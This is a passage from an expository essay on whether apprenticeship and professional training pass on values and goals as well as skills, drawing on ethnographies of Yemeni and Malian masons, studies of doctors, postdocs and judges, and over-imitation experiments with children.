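Marchand went to Sana'a hoping to work with house builders. Masons were building a minaret at the end of his road, and he sat on the kerb each morning to watch. They worked from the inside, without scaffolding, so that the outer wall and the spiral staircase rose together. In the Social Science Space interview *Trevor Marchand on Craft*, he recalls that the master eventually came down to ask what he was doing and invited him to the top. Marchand followed him along a wall sixty centimetres thick, with a drop of about thirty-five metres on one side, and started work the next day. He stayed for thirteen months and worked on two minarets, mostly with the labourers in the stairwell and sometimes at the top as an apprentice.

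Marchand's employers, the al-Maswari family, had built some twenty-five minarets in and around the city by 1996. In *In the shadow of a master* (2002), Marchand describes how their chief mason, Muhammad al-Maswari, watched everyone else's bricklaying while doing his own. He once told a younger mason, Abdullah al-Samawi, that his bricks were off the curve. Abdullah checked them with a rope fixed to a post at the centre of the tower and found that they leaned inwards by little more than a centimetre. He already held the rank of master, but still accepted correction without arguing. The standard was partly a matter of the family's style and partly one of safety, since a misaligned tower may collapse.

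Marchand saw strict discipline on the site. Labourers and apprentices could not ask questions, because a question affronted a master's standing, although the masons tolerated some from him as a foreign researcher. An apprentice who fell out of favour went back to being a labourer and might be replaced. This looks like the submission to authority that Polanyi described, but in Sana'a silence also protected the master's position. Dabrowska (2002), in her *Book Review* of Marchand's study of the masons, reports his conclusion that more open discussion of what a master builder knows would undermine his power and this way of teaching.

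The moral training that Marchand describes mostly concerned public conduct. It mattered to the masons that people saw them praying regularly and keeping the Ramadan fast, because clients trusted pious builders more. Apprentices saw this every day and learned that a good mason behaves this way. But they had also grown up in a Muslim country, and many must have prayed and fasted long before their apprenticeship. We also cannot tell how devout a mason was from his behaviour on site, since piety brought in customers.

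Marchand's doctoral thesis, *Moulding Minaret Makers* (1999), relates the stages of the trade to three levels of Islamic spiritual progress: *islam* (submission), *iman* (faith) and *ihsan* (excellence). The labourer learns discipline, the apprentice learns to understand what he is making, and the master gives the work his full attention. The comparison makes it easier to see how the builders' training resembled a religious one, but it does not show that masters were more devout than labourers.

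Muhammad had a purpose beyond earning a living. He had helped revive traditional building in the city, and one morning, looking at some new concrete office towers, he told Marchand that the minaret would still be standing long after they had crumbled. His apprentices had to learn to build in brick and stone to his standard, but they could do so without agreeing with him about concrete.

### Mud masons in Mali and woodworkers in London

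Marchand next worked with masons in Djenné, a town of mud-brick buildings in Mali, and then enrolled on a two-year course in fine woodwork at the Building Crafts College in London. In a 2008 paper comparing the three groups, he argues that apprenticeship teaches technical skill and also provides a grounding for "personal formation". He found that craftspeople in all three places learned largely by watching, imitating and repeating, with few words.

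In Djenné, a boy's parents usually made a spoken agreement with the master, so the boy's position was more secure than in Sana'a. Apprentices there joked with the masters and could question them more freely. Since they too became masons, the silence in Sana'a was evidently a custom of that building site rather than a requirement of bricklaying.

Djenné masons began the day with benedictions meant to protect the workers and bring prosperity to the people who would live in the house. Clients relied on these and wanted to see them performed. A master taught them only to apprentices he knew well and trusted. For a client who would not feel safe in a house built without them, the benedictions are part of building it properly, while an engineer would call them a habit that makes no difference to the wall. Whether a step is part of the technique can therefore depend on who is judging the result.

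Djenné's standards also changed over time. *Negotiating Licence and Limits* (2011) describes how recognised masters there innovate and so widen what the public accepts as authentic Djenné architecture. In *For the Love of Masonry*, Marchand records five of the town's masons talking about their trade, including conflict between older and younger men.

The London trainees studied in a more school-like setting. They sat written exams and had to calculate the proportions of their furniture, whereas many of the young men Marchand had worked with in Yemen and Mali could not read or do written sums. *Managing Pleasurable Pursuits* reports that most of the trainees wanted to make bespoke furniture and to control how they designed, produced and sold it. For many, this was part of a search for enjoyable work and a satisfying life. *The Pursuit of Pleasurable Work* (Marchand 2021) connects this search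 to a wider longing for meaningful work.

These trainees chose the college because they wanted a technique that would serve a purpose they already had. They did pick up standards there, and Marchand praises instructors who showed by example how to be responsible towards clients and keep to a budget. But the trainees did not hear a master bargaining with suppliers and discussing money with clients, as apprentices in Sana'a and Djenné did every day. Many later found it hard to set up on their own, although this was what they most wanted. Marchand adds that trainees, workshop staff and administrators all largely ignored the need for business training, perhaps because it did not fit the life the trainees had in mind.

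The contrast with Yemen is only partial, because builders there had often chosen their trade too. MBI Al Jaber Foundation's *Professor Trevor Marchand, Emeritus Professor of Social Anthropology at SOAS*, a report of a lecture, records that men who wanted to become builders used to move to the larger towns, find work as labourers and hope that a master would take them on. Like the Londoners, a man who moved to Sana'a for this reason already wanted to learn the trade before he found a master.

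### Butchers who could not see the cutting

Lave and Wenger thought that apprenticeship sometimes fails. Their example comes from a 1972 study by Marshall of apprentice meat cutters in American supermarkets. The apprentices spent part of their time at a trade school, where they learned to make wholesale cuts that the stores did not use and to sharpen knives, even though a company regularly delivered sharp ones to the stores.

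In the stores, managers wanted to sell a lot of meat at low cost, and teaching took skilled cutters away from their work. Managers usually put a new apprentice on the automatic wrapping machine. If he did well, he stayed there until another apprentice arrived to replace him, which could take years. In some stores he could not even see the cutters from the machine. When a manager told one such apprentice to take some badly arranged trays back to the cutting room, the apprentice was afraid to go in. He explained, "I feel so out of place there."

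The butchers' apprentices started with a finishing task, wrapping meat, just as the tailors' apprentices started by sewing on buttons. But the tailors' apprentices could watch the master cut cloth every day and knew that their turn would come. Butchers' apprentices got more practice at cutting in stores in poor neighbourhoods, because mistakes cost less there. A learner has to see what skilled people do, and somebody has to have a reason to let him try it, so spending years near them is not enough. An apprentice who is afraid to enter the cutting room is unlikely to learn what the cutters consider good work, let alone why they care about it.

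### Stealing the craft in Crete

In the workshops of a small Cretan town, Herzfeld shows in *The Body Impolitic* (2004), masters deliberately and systematically kept apprentices from learning, so the boys had to learn by stealth and guile. An apprentice would look bored so that a jealous master would not notice how closely he was watching. Sutton (2006), in his review of the book, explains that apprentices also learned to be polite to high-status customers while mocking them behind their backs. By "stealing" the master's technique, a boy showed that he was a worthy adversary and might one day make a good partner. Sutton compares this with the shepherds in one of Herzfeld's earlier studies, who stole each other's sheep to make friends.

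The Cretan apprentices did learn values, though hardly the ones a master would recite to a customer. A boy got nowhere until he outwitted his master, so if apprentices learn values from what a master does and rewards rather than from what he says, we should expect them to learn cunning and defiance. The same reasoning applies to any workshop where the official virtues differ from the conduct that gets people ahead.

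The boys may also have brought some of these attitudes with them from the street, and the workshop probably strengthened them. Herzfeld, in *The cultural politics of gesture* (2009), writes that the sullen stance of Cretan craft apprentices reflects a wider Greek self-image as resentful and cunning. Men in Cretan coffee houses likewise admired nerve, despised fussiness, and saw careful measurement in craftwork as a sign of weakness, whereas the London college examined its trainees on it. Herzfeld (2012), in *Ritmo, tempo y tiempo histórico*, calls the resentment of such artisans a trap because it marginalizes them further.

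### Relatives, strangers and a missing comparison

All of these studies are small. Lave worked in a single alley and Marchand with a single team in Sana'a. An anthropologist who carries bricks for a year can see things a questionnaire would miss, such as the look on a mason's face when somebody corrects him, but cannot tell how common they are. Lave and Marchand also sympathised with what they saw. Lave writes that she admired the tailors' apprenticeship, and Marchand says that his research has always had a political slant because he wants the public to value manual skill more.

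Neither researcher followed a similar group of young people who did not become apprentices. A Liberian boy who becomes more respectful and responsible during five years in a tailor's shop may simply be growing up, and a boy who sold fruit instead might have changed as much. Lave devised a dozen experiments to test a different idea, that schooling trains the mind in a way that carries over to new problems. She found that tailors did arithmetic very differently in the experiments than in their shops, whether or not they had been to school. If even arithmetic depends so much on the setting, the respect an apprentice shows in front of his master may not carry over outside the shop.

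Family ties also make it harder to tell where an apprentice's values come from. Among the Maya midwives of Yucatán, another of Lave and Wenger's cases, a girl who takes up the work most likely has a mother or grandmother who does it. Long before she decides to become a midwife, she has run errands for births and heard stories of difficult ones. If she then cares about the same things as her mother, nobody can say how much of this came from learning midwifery and how much from being her daughter. The tailors are a somewhat better case for separating the two influences. The anthropologist Esther Goody argued that West African craftsmen first trained their own children, then other relatives and later strangers, and formal apprenticeships like those in Monrovia belong to the later part of this history. But apprentices there still lived in their masters' households, so they were partly brought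 up by the people who trained them.

While Marchand worked for the al-Maswaris, they were shifting from training relatives to training strangers. The founder of the business had trained his four sons, but building minarets then made the family comfortable enough that many of its younger members could stay in education and look for work that was better paid and easier on the body. Muhammad and his brother Ahmad therefore took on apprentices from outside the family, many of them from villages south of the capital, although Muhammad knew that this would undermine the family's fame. Growing up among minaret builders had evidently not been enough to make the younger al-Maswaris want to build minarets. Finding out what the outside apprentices chose to build once they had their own clients and concrete paid better than brick would be a better test of whether Muhammad's purpose could be passed on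 with his skill.

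## Doctors, postdocs and judges: does training change what people aim for?

Unlike the masons of Sana'a, some modern professionals leave written records of their work, so researchers can follow them long after their training. American doctors bill the government for treating elderly patients, scientists apply for patents, and judges publish their opinions. Researchers have used these records to check whether people work differently after a particular training, and whether they would have done so anyway.

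### Doctors who move to another region

After medical school, American doctors spend several years as residents in a hospital, where they see every day how many scans, referrals and nights in hospital their senior colleagues order. These amounts vary greatly across the country. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, spends far more per patient in some regions than in others. The extra spending does not necessarily improve patients' health, according to George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014).

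Chen, Petterson and colleagues (2014), in *Spending Patterns in Region of Residency Training and Subsequent Expenditures for Care*, asked whether doctors keep the spending habits of the region where they trained. They randomly sampled 2,851 family doctors and internists who had finished residency between 1992 and 2010, and looked at what Medicare paid for these doctors' 491,948 patients in 2011. They sorted regions into low, average and high spending, then compared doctors who worked in the same kind of region but had trained in different kinds.

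Among doctors practising in high-spending regions, those who had trained in a high-spending region cost Medicare $1,926 more per patient per year than those who had trained in a low-spending one. The gap was $897 in average-spending regions and $533 in low-spending regions, though the $533 gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Across all regions, the raw gap was $1,847. It fell to $522, or 7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 12 per cent), when Chen and colleagues adjusted for characteristics of the patients, communities and doctors. More than two-thirds of the raw gap therefore reflected factors other than where the doctors had trained.

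Selection may also explain some of the remaining 7 per cent. Of the 1,024 doctors who trained in low-spending regions, 674 went on to practise in one and only 97 moved to a high-spending region, so those 97 may be unusual. The American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns* reports that the doctors who trained in high-spending regions also included more graduates of foreign medical schools, who spend more per patient on average. Researchers can adjust for where a doctor went to medical school, but not for whether she already liked to order every test before she applied for a residency, because nobody records that.

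The gap was widest among recent trainees. Within seven years of residency it was 29 per cent, or $2,434 per patient, and George Washington University reports that it persisted for up to 15 years. Among doctors 16 to 19 years out, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference. But all the claims came from 2011, so the study compared different groups of doctors rather than following the same ones over time, and the most experienced doctors in the sample had trained in the early 1990s. The effect of training probably wears off, but regional differences in training may also have been smaller then.

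Later colleagues are one likely reason for the fading. *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* (Weng, Van Parys and colleagues, 2020) followed 2,714 internists who took their first certifying exam in 2002, moved to a new region after residency and took another exam about a decade later. On some questions, the correct answer was the least intensive treatment, such as watching and waiting instead of operating. Among doctors with the same first score, those who had moved to the regions with the most intensive care scored around the 44th percentile on these questions in the later exam, compared with the 53rd for those who had moved to the regions with the least intensive care.

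The difference is small, about half a question per doctor on a typical examination with 16 such questions. The doctors had also chosen where to move, and those in intensive regions did worse on the whole examination by about as much. Working there may leave less time to keep up with medicine. Training seems to matter even less in emergency departments. *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* reports that medical education did not explain why some emergency doctors cost more than others. Experience did, but mainly because high-cost and low-cost doctors gradually moved to different workplaces.

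The residents in Chen's study probably learned a standard for what a careful doctor does for a patient with back pain, rather than a wish to spend Medicare's money. Sirovich and colleagues found support for this in examination results. The Geisel School of Medicine's *Residency Training Predicts Physicians’ Ability to Practice Conservatively* reports that doctors who had trained in places with less intensive care were better at decisions that spare patients unnecessary treatment. Doctors taking an examination all read about the same patient and get marks for the right answer. One who picks the operation when she should have waited has probably misjudged what good care is, though she may want the patient to get well as much as anyone.

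### Postdocs and the attitudes they did not choose

Postdocs usually choose their advisers with some care, which makes it hard to separate an adviser's influence from selection. Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, argue that this problem is less severe than it seems because people choose each other on only a few traits. They call this partially deliberate matching. A young biologist might join a laboratory because it works on the protein she cares about, then live for years with its head's views on money, students, weekends and patents, which she never considered when choosing. Similarly, Tanaka chose the baker at the Osaka hotel for his bread. If he had also been a passionate trade unionist, she would have been exposed to his views on unions too.

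Such accidents are useful to researchers because they rule out the attitude as a cause of the choice. Liu and colleagues studied academic biomedical scientists' attitudes to commercial science, meaning research that leads to something a company could sell. They used patents as the sign of it. They found that young scientists whose advisers patented tended to take up patenting themselves, and they conclude that the advisers influenced them.

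The traits postdocs use to choose an adviser can be correlated with traits they didn't consider. Scientists who work on drug targets patent more than scientists who work on the evolution of yeast, so a postdoc who picks an adviser for the research topic may get both an adviser who patents and a project that can be patented. Liu and colleagues corrected for this problem in two ways.

One was to weight the data. Suppose 100 postdocs work on drugs and 80 of them join advisers who patent, while another 100 work on yeast and 20 of them do. Suppose also that a patenting adviser raises a postdoc's chance of patenting by 10 percentage points in either field, from 20 to 30 per cent for drugs and from 5 to 15 per cent for yeast. In a simple comparison, 27 per cent of postdocs with patenting advisers go on to patent, against 8 per cent of the others. This 19-point gap is nearly twice the true effect,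 because most of the postdocs with patenting advisers work on drugs.

The weighting counts each postdoc in inverse proportion to her chance, given her field, of getting the kind of adviser she got. Yeast researchers had a 20 per cent chance of getting a patenting adviser, so each one who did counts five times. Drug researchers had an 80 per cent chance, so each one who did counts 1.25 times. After weighting, both groups of postdocs contain equal numbers from each field. The rates become 22.5 and 12.5 per cent, which gives the correct gap of 10 percentage points. The method corrects only for traits that the researchers have recorded, so an unrecorded ambition to found a company can still distort the comparison.

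Their other correction, called instrumental variables, is meant to address such hidden traits. It requires something that made a postdoc more or less likely to join a patenting adviser but could affect her own patenting in no other way. For example, a hypothetical postdoc might have to live near her husband's job, in a city where most laboratory heads hold patents, though she did not choose them for that reason. But if the city also has many biotechnology firms, she might have started patenting there whoever her adviser was, and the method would wrongly attribute her patenting to the adviser. Liu and colleagues also used qualitative evidence to support their interpretation. It helps that all the methods support the same conclusion, since each can fail for a different reason.

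A patent is nevertheless an ambiguous sign of what a scientist wants. She could learn from an adviser how to recognise a patentable result and what to do next, just as she learns the technique of running his equipment. She may also have learned a standard, that a respectable scientist can hold patents. Or she may now want her work to reach patients, or to make her rich. Choosing her next problem *because* it might lead to a product would be better evidence of a changed purpose than patenting a result she already had.

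### Students who got their mentors at random

Eesley and Wang (2017), in *Social influence in career choice*, avoided the matching problem by randomly assigning mentors in a ten-week elective course where each team of students worked on an idea for a start-up. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, each team had two mentors who knew its industry and were expected to give it five to ten hours. Some mentors were entrepreneurs and others were not. The entrepreneurial students could not seek out the entrepreneurial mentors, so a later difference between the groups should be due to the mentors.

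Students with entrepreneurs as mentors were more likely to join a young company after their studies, and the effect was stronger for students with two such mentors than for those with one. It was concentrated among students whose parents were not entrepreneurs, as one would expect if the mentors supplied something that entrepreneurs' children had already got at home. But the mentors made no difference to whether students founded a company of their own.

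The students were randomly assigned to mentors, but they had all chosen an elective on entrepreneurship, so the result applies to people who are already curious about start-ups. The mentors also gave each team only five to ten hours, whereas the Liberian tailors' apprentices lived with them for years. It is striking that so little contact changed anybody's career, and it suggests that the students did not need to change much to act differently.

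A student might join a start-up because she has come to want a life like her mentor's. Or she might always have wanted interesting work and learned from him that a start-up offers it, or that losing such a job is not a disaster. He might also have introduced her to someone who was hiring. Random assignment shows that the mentor made the difference, but not whether he changed her aims, her beliefs or her opportunities.

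Students' stated preferences are also incomplete evidence of what they aim for. *Mentoring, educational preferences, and career choice* (2026) reports two randomised trials in Bhutan, in which mentors only a little older than the students encouraged them towards science or vocational training. The students became more interested and felt better informed, but few more of them applied or enrolled. Either the new interest was too weak to act on, or something else stood in the way. In Eesley and Wang's trial, by contrast, the change we know about is in behaviour.

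### Federal judges at an economics course

The American legal scholar Henry Manne ran an economics course for sitting federal judges from 1976 to 1998. By 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended. The course lasted at least two weeks and took place in a beachside hotel. Donations, largely from business, paid for it. A reporter who watched an early session described classes six days a week, from nine in the morning until sometimes past ten at night. The lecturers, who included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, taught supply and demand, property rights, regulation, some statistics and, above all, how to weigh the costs of a legal rule against its benefits.

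Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared the same judges before and after the course, using about 200,000 federal appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from the lower courts from 1992 to 2003. Their method, difference-in-differences, also accounts for changes among other judges over the same period. For example, one judge might vote against a government agency in 20 per cent of cases before the course and 40 per cent afterwards, while a colleague on the same court, who attends in another year, goes from 25 to 30 per cent. The estimated effect is the first judge's change of 20 points minus the colleague's 5, or 15 points.

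The comparison includes only judges who attended at some point, because those who never did were different to begin with. It therefore depends on the timing of attendance being more or less accidental, which it partly was for much of the period. The organisers invited every federal judge and accepted them in the order they applied, and when a session was full the rest had to wait for a later one. The courts also assign cases mostly at random, so judges returning from the course could not pick cases to suit their new ideas.

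Ash and colleagues used a program that learns which words occur in similar contexts to score how close each opinion's vocabulary came to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". In the six years after the course, judges moved towards this vocabulary by about a third of a standard deviation, or about half a standard deviation if they attended before 1987, when the ideas were newer. Over the judges' whole careers the difference disappears. The judges may have gone back to their old way of writing, but colleagues who attended later were also catching up with them, so the comparison cannot show how long the effect lasted.

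After the course, the judges were also about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment (confidence interval roughly 3 to 29 points). In the lower courts, the chance that a convicted defendant went to prison rose by about 6 percentage points (roughly 1 to 12). Prison sentences also became about 20 per cent longer, although that estimate is less reliable because it depends more on how Ash and colleagues set up the calculation.

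Ash and colleagues note that judges' votes in regulation cases were already shifting in the three years before they attended the course, which weakens the result. Some judges may have been turning against regulation anyway and attended for that reason. But the earlier shift disappears in several reasonable variants of the analysis, while the later jump remains, so the course probably had some effect, though perhaps a smaller one. Ash and colleagues also calculate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative rulings since the 1970s. This figure is less reliable because it rests on an estimated 5-point change in conservative votes, and the true change could easily be zero.

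### A changed belief or a changed goal

Robert Carter, a district judge who took the course, called himself a social progressive and thought the economists there had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". He still came away convinced that social good has a price, and said he now weighed this cost against the gain. If his account is right, he kept his aims and learned a new theory of how to achieve them. His remark comes from a collection of tributes by grateful judges, so it may not be typical.

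We can hardly tell from rulings alone whether other judges changed in the same way. Suppose a judge strikes down a pollution rule whenever *w* × *C* is greater than *B*, where *B* is the benefit she expects from the rule, *C* is the cost she expects, and *w* is how much a dollar of cost matters to her compared with a dollar of benefit. Before the course, she puts the benefit at $10 million and the cost at $6 million, weighs them equally and upholds the rule. An economist then persuades her to count the factories that nobody will build because of the rule, so she doubles her estimate of the cost to $12 million and strikes it down. Another judge, who started with the same estimates and weights, still puts the cost at $6 million but has come to care twice as much about costs to business, so he strikes the rule down too. Both judges now vote the same way, although only he has changed his goal.

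The two judges would decide differently if both had to accept the same figures. If the parties agreed that the rule cost $6 million in all, she would go back to upholding it and he would not. Parties in real cases rarely agree on every figure that matters, so researchers have to look for less direct evidence.

Ash and colleagues found no clear change in how the judges voted in appeals unrelated to labour or regulation, such as those about free speech or privacy. If the course had turned the judges into conservatives, they should have voted more conservatively in those cases too. This suggests that the course changed their beliefs, since their votes moved mainly where economics was relevant. However, the estimates are not precise enough to exclude a small general shift.

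A change of belief could also explain harsher sentences. In the economic theory of crime, a punishment deters if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than what the criminal stands to gain. If a theft brings in $500 and the police catch one thief in four, the penalty has to be equivalent to losing more than $2,000. A judge who learns this may start sending more people to prison even though her aim is still to reduce crime. Later research suggests that swift and certain punishment may deter better than severe punishment. A judge whose beliefs alone had changed ought to become more lenient after reading it, while one who had come to want criminals to suffer would have no reason to.

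The rise in prison sentences was 8 points for crimes not involving drugs and just under 5 for drug crimes, but both estimates are so uncertain that the gap between them could be chance. Ash and colleagues suggest that the rise was smaller for drug crimes because lecturers such as Friedman wanted to legalise drugs.

The course taught judges what to aim for as well as facts about consequences. Law and economics, the school of thought behind it, holds that judges *should* aim for efficient rules. A judge who used to ask whether the statute supported the agency, and now asks whether the rule is worth its cost, has a new standard for a good decision. Armen Alchian, one of the lecturers, told his class, "I'm trying to change your view of the world", and explained that what they thought was bad might not be. The judges' use of statistical language did not rise and may have fallen, so they seem to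 have learned a way of judging rules more than the technique of testing them.

The course may also have changed a few judges' allegiances. After attending, judges appointed by Republican presidents were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, and to be promoted to a higher court. The organisers kept sending judges material and inviting them to further events, so new friends and hopes of promotion may explain part of the apparent influence of ideas.

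Whether a goal has changed also depends on which goal we mean. For most students, working for a start-up is a means to other goals, such as an interesting life or a good income, so a new belief about start-ups is enough to create or remove the desire to work for one. Similarly, weighing costs became one of Carter's aims in deciding cases because he thought it would serve his existing progressive aims. Whether a judge has a new theory or a new purpose makes no difference to a defendant he sends to prison, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the judge will do when the theory turns out to be wrong.

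### Reasons given aloud and habits picked up at work

Polanyi thought that an apprentice must trust her master because nobody can state the grounds for what the master does. Manne's lecturers did state their grounds, in textbooks and on blackboards. Their pupils were judges, experienced in legal argument and appointed for life, who did not depend on a teacher for their living. The judges' rulings seem to have changed all the same, so people can pick up a new standard without years at somebody's side. The lecturers' reputation probably helped, since people tend to believe those whom others admire. Two weeks of shared meals and first names at the beach probably helped too. But because the lecturers had stated their grounds, an unconvinced judge could still say exactly which argument he rejected.

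Henry Butler, who later directed the programme, used to tell departing judges that "there really should not be many different results in your cases". He may have meant it, since teachers can state every argument openly and still fail to foresee what their pupils will do with it. The course hardly dealt with criminal law, and nobody could have predicted whether economics would make judges harsher or more lenient, because economics also teaches that prisons are expensive and that prisoners produce nothing.

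Residents learn how much to spend on patients in a less open way. Senior doctors probably don't tell them to order unnecessary scans. A resident sees that everyone orders one for a certain kind of headache, starts doing the same, and after three years would feel careless if she didn't. If asked why, she would talk about the patient, not the hospital where she trained. An argument against wasteful medicine might not change what she does, because she doesn't think her own scans are wasteful, but she might change after a few years among colleagues who send such patients home without a scan.

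## Children who copy useless steps and insist that others do the same

A young doctor who orders the same scans as her seniors often can't tell which of them help the patient. Psychologists have tested small children on an easier problem, in which an adult opens a box and the child can see that some of the steps do nothing. Most children copy the useless steps anyway, which psychologists call over-imitation. Some also object when somebody else leaves a useless step out. These children seem to have learned a norm together with the technique, although the lesson took only a few minutes and often nobody had mentioned right or wrong.

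### A hole that leads nowhere

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) used two plastic boxes, one clear and one opaque but otherwise identical. Each had a hole in the top, under a bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a small door. The front hole led into a tube with a reward at the bottom, while the top hole led only to a barrier. A demonstrator opened the box with a metal rod in four steps.

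1. She hit the bolt three times and then pushed or dragged it out of the way.
2. She put the rod into the top hole, where it struck the barrier.
3. She opened the door at the front.
4. She put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the reward.

Only the last two steps were useful. Nobody watching her open the opaque box could know this, but anyone watching her open the clear one could see the barrier stop the rod.

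The learners were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, who worked for food, and 16 children aged three and four from nurseries in Scotland, who worked for stickers. Half of each group began with the opaque box and half with the clear one. Each learner watched three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two, then repeated the routine with the other box.

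Horner and Whiten measured what share of each learner's attempts to put the rod into a hole went into the useless top hole. A child who uses that hole four times and then gets the sticker at the first try scores 80 per cent. Among the chimpanzees that began with the opaque box, the median was 59 per cent, and it fell to 6 per cent when they moved to the clear one. Those that began with the clear box had a median of zero and hardly used the top hole of the opaque box later, so they seem to have remembered what they had seen. The children who began with the opaque box had a median of 71 per cent with it and 80 per cent with the clear one. Those who began with the clear box had a median of 75 per cent with it and 80 per cent with the opaque one. None of the differences among the children was significant, and they copied the useless steps just as faithfully when they could see that the steps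 were useless.

The children were probably not copying to please an adult who was watching. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter that the game was about copying her, so in the main study she told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, then left the room while a hidden camera recorded. Most children even put the bolt and the door back before calling her, which removed the evidence of how closely they had copied.

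The demonstrator was human for both species, so the chimpanzees may have had less reason to copy her. But *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reports that the few later studies of apes had similar results.

### Cause, company or rule

Suppose an adult taps a box, opens its door and takes out a sticker, and a child then taps the box too. The child may have any of three reasons for tapping.

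- *She thinks that the tap helps.* On this view she has made a mistake about causes. She assumes that an adult who does something on purpose has a practical reason for it.
- *She wants to be like the adult.* She knows that the tap does nothing, but she enjoys doing what the adult did or hopes that the adult will like her for it.
- *She thinks that this is how it is done.* Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, compare this to football. Players could get the ball over the line more easily by carrying it, but then they would not be playing football. In the same way, the child may regard the tap as part of the activity.

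Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argued for the first explanation. Children grow up among objects whose workings they cannot see, so it usually helps them to treat an adult's deliberate actions as necessary. If they do this automatically, they should keep copying useless steps even when they try not to.

Lyons and colleagues first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An adult tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and he praised children who said that he hadn't needed the feather. He then opened new, largely transparent puzzle objects, again adding useless steps, and left the room. The children performed these steps far more often than other children who hadn't seen a demonstration. Those who had been best at recognizing that the feather was unnecessary copied as much as the rest.

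The adult told another 29 children to watch for anything "silly and extra" and leave it out, but they copied the useless steps about as often as children who had not been warned. He also told the first group that the study was over, then pretended to be in a hurry and asked them to check whether his assistant had put the toys back inside the objects. The children used the useless steps about as often as before with two of the three objects. They used them less with the third, but still four times as often as children who had never seen the adult open it.

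For the last test, Lyons and colleagues built an object in two halves. An adult performed a useless action on one half and a useful one on the other. When a connecting piece joined the halves, children tended to copy both actions. Without the piece, they did the useless action not significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Even babies expect that one object cannot move another without touching it, so the children could hardly have thought that the useless action helped then. If they had only wanted to be like the adult, removing the piece should have made no difference. However, the comparison included only 29 children.

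The children sometimes copied a useless step but improved the technique for doing it. One object contained a metal basket that the adult turned, unnecessarily, by an awkward handle near its centre. Of the children who copied this step after seeing him use that handle, 78 per cent found an easier way to turn the basket.

Confusion about causes does not easily explain the copying in other experiments. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used simple objects that the children already knew, yet 62 per cent of the children copied at least one useless step. Older children copied more than younger ones. Children who had copied a step later rated it as sillier than did those who had not, so they probably did not think it was necessary.

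Whether children copy useless steps also depends on who is with them. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and Blank in which children watched two adults open a container, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Children performed the useless steps if the adult who had used them stayed, and skipped them if she had left. All of the children had seen that the container opened without these steps, so they apparently copied for the sake of the person in front of them.

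If over-imitation depends on wanting to be like other people, autistic children might do less of it, since many of them take less interest in the social side of imitation. At least two studies in the review found that autistic children copied fewer useless steps than other children, but two found no difference.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) also describe a milder version of the causal explanation, in which children copy everything at first and may later drop what they don't need. This would be a sensible policy for any beginner. The British laboratory that tried to machine its laser electrodes to an impossible precision had similarly followed its source's instructions, but it took too long to drop a requirement it didn't need.

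### A puppet that leaves the step out

In 2011, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson asked children what they would do with the box, and why, before the children had their own turn. Hoehl and colleagues report that most said they would perform both the useful and the useless action. They could explain the useful action by what it did, but many said they did not know why they would perform the useless one, and many were unsure whether they needed it to get the reward. They therefore had no clear false theory of how the box worked, but they did not cite a rule either. Young children may have reasons that they can't yet put into words.

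Kenward reported in 2012 that children criticised a puppet for skipping the useless step. A wish to be like the demonstrator cannot easily explain this. As Hoehl and colleagues point out, the child would also have to believe that the demonstrator wants everyone to copy her and that the child is responsible for making sure they do. A child who mistakenly thought the step was needed to get the reward might protest beforehand to save the puppet from failing, but this mistake cannot explain a protest made after the puppet has the reward.

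Keupp and colleagues used this difference in timing in their study of 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds. In one of three games, the adult turned a clock hand on a small box, then lifted barriers on a separate apparatus so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. The clock hand had no connection with the bell. For half the children, the adult called this "ringing the bells". For the others, she first showed how to ring the bell, then said she would show them something else, called it "daxing" and performed the whole sequence. The made-up word suggested an activity with its own proper method.

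Each child had a turn. Then a puppet played twice, once with the useless step and once without, and rang the bell both times. The adult had turned away and seemed to be writing.

About half of the children protested at least once when the puppet left out the step, and they did so in 29 per cent of the trials where they had the chance. They hardly ever protested when it included the step. In 84 per cent of the clear protests, the child used words such as "must" or "wrong" rather than merely telling the puppet what to do. Children who had seen "daxing" protested more than those who had seen "ringing the bells", even when Keupp and colleagues counted only protests made after the bell had rung. When the adult asked whether the puppet had played correctly, five-year-olds tended to say it had made a mistake by omitting the step. Three-year-olds' answers were no better than guesses, although some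 of them had protested.

The children had already met the puppet in a warm-up, where it made obvious mistakes that they could correct, so they may have been readier to find fault than they would be in a playground. But this would not explain why they criticised the puppet almost only when it left the step out, or why the name of the game seemed to matter. Keupp and colleagues changed both the name and the order in which the children learned things, so we cannot tell which change had the effect.

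The framing changed how much the children objected but had no detectable effect on how much they copied. Every child copied a useless step at least once on the first attempts, and all but one did so again after seeing the puppet succeed without it, but only about half ever objected. Some of the others may have been shy, but some probably copied the step without regarding it as a rule for everyone. Similarly, an apprentice who taps the side of the bowl because her master does may have acquired only a habit. We would have better evidence of a norm if she told a newcomer off for not tapping it.

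### From a single act to a rule

In the "daxing" game, the adult hinted that there was a proper way to play. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, removed as many such hints as they could. In their first experiment, 48 three-year-olds watched a woman rummage in her bag, take out two objects with a laugh and do something pointless with them. She might, for example, use a hooked stick to pull the other object towards her. A puppet then moved the same object by holding the stick upright on top of it. Both methods had much the same result, so children could object only to the way the puppet had done it.

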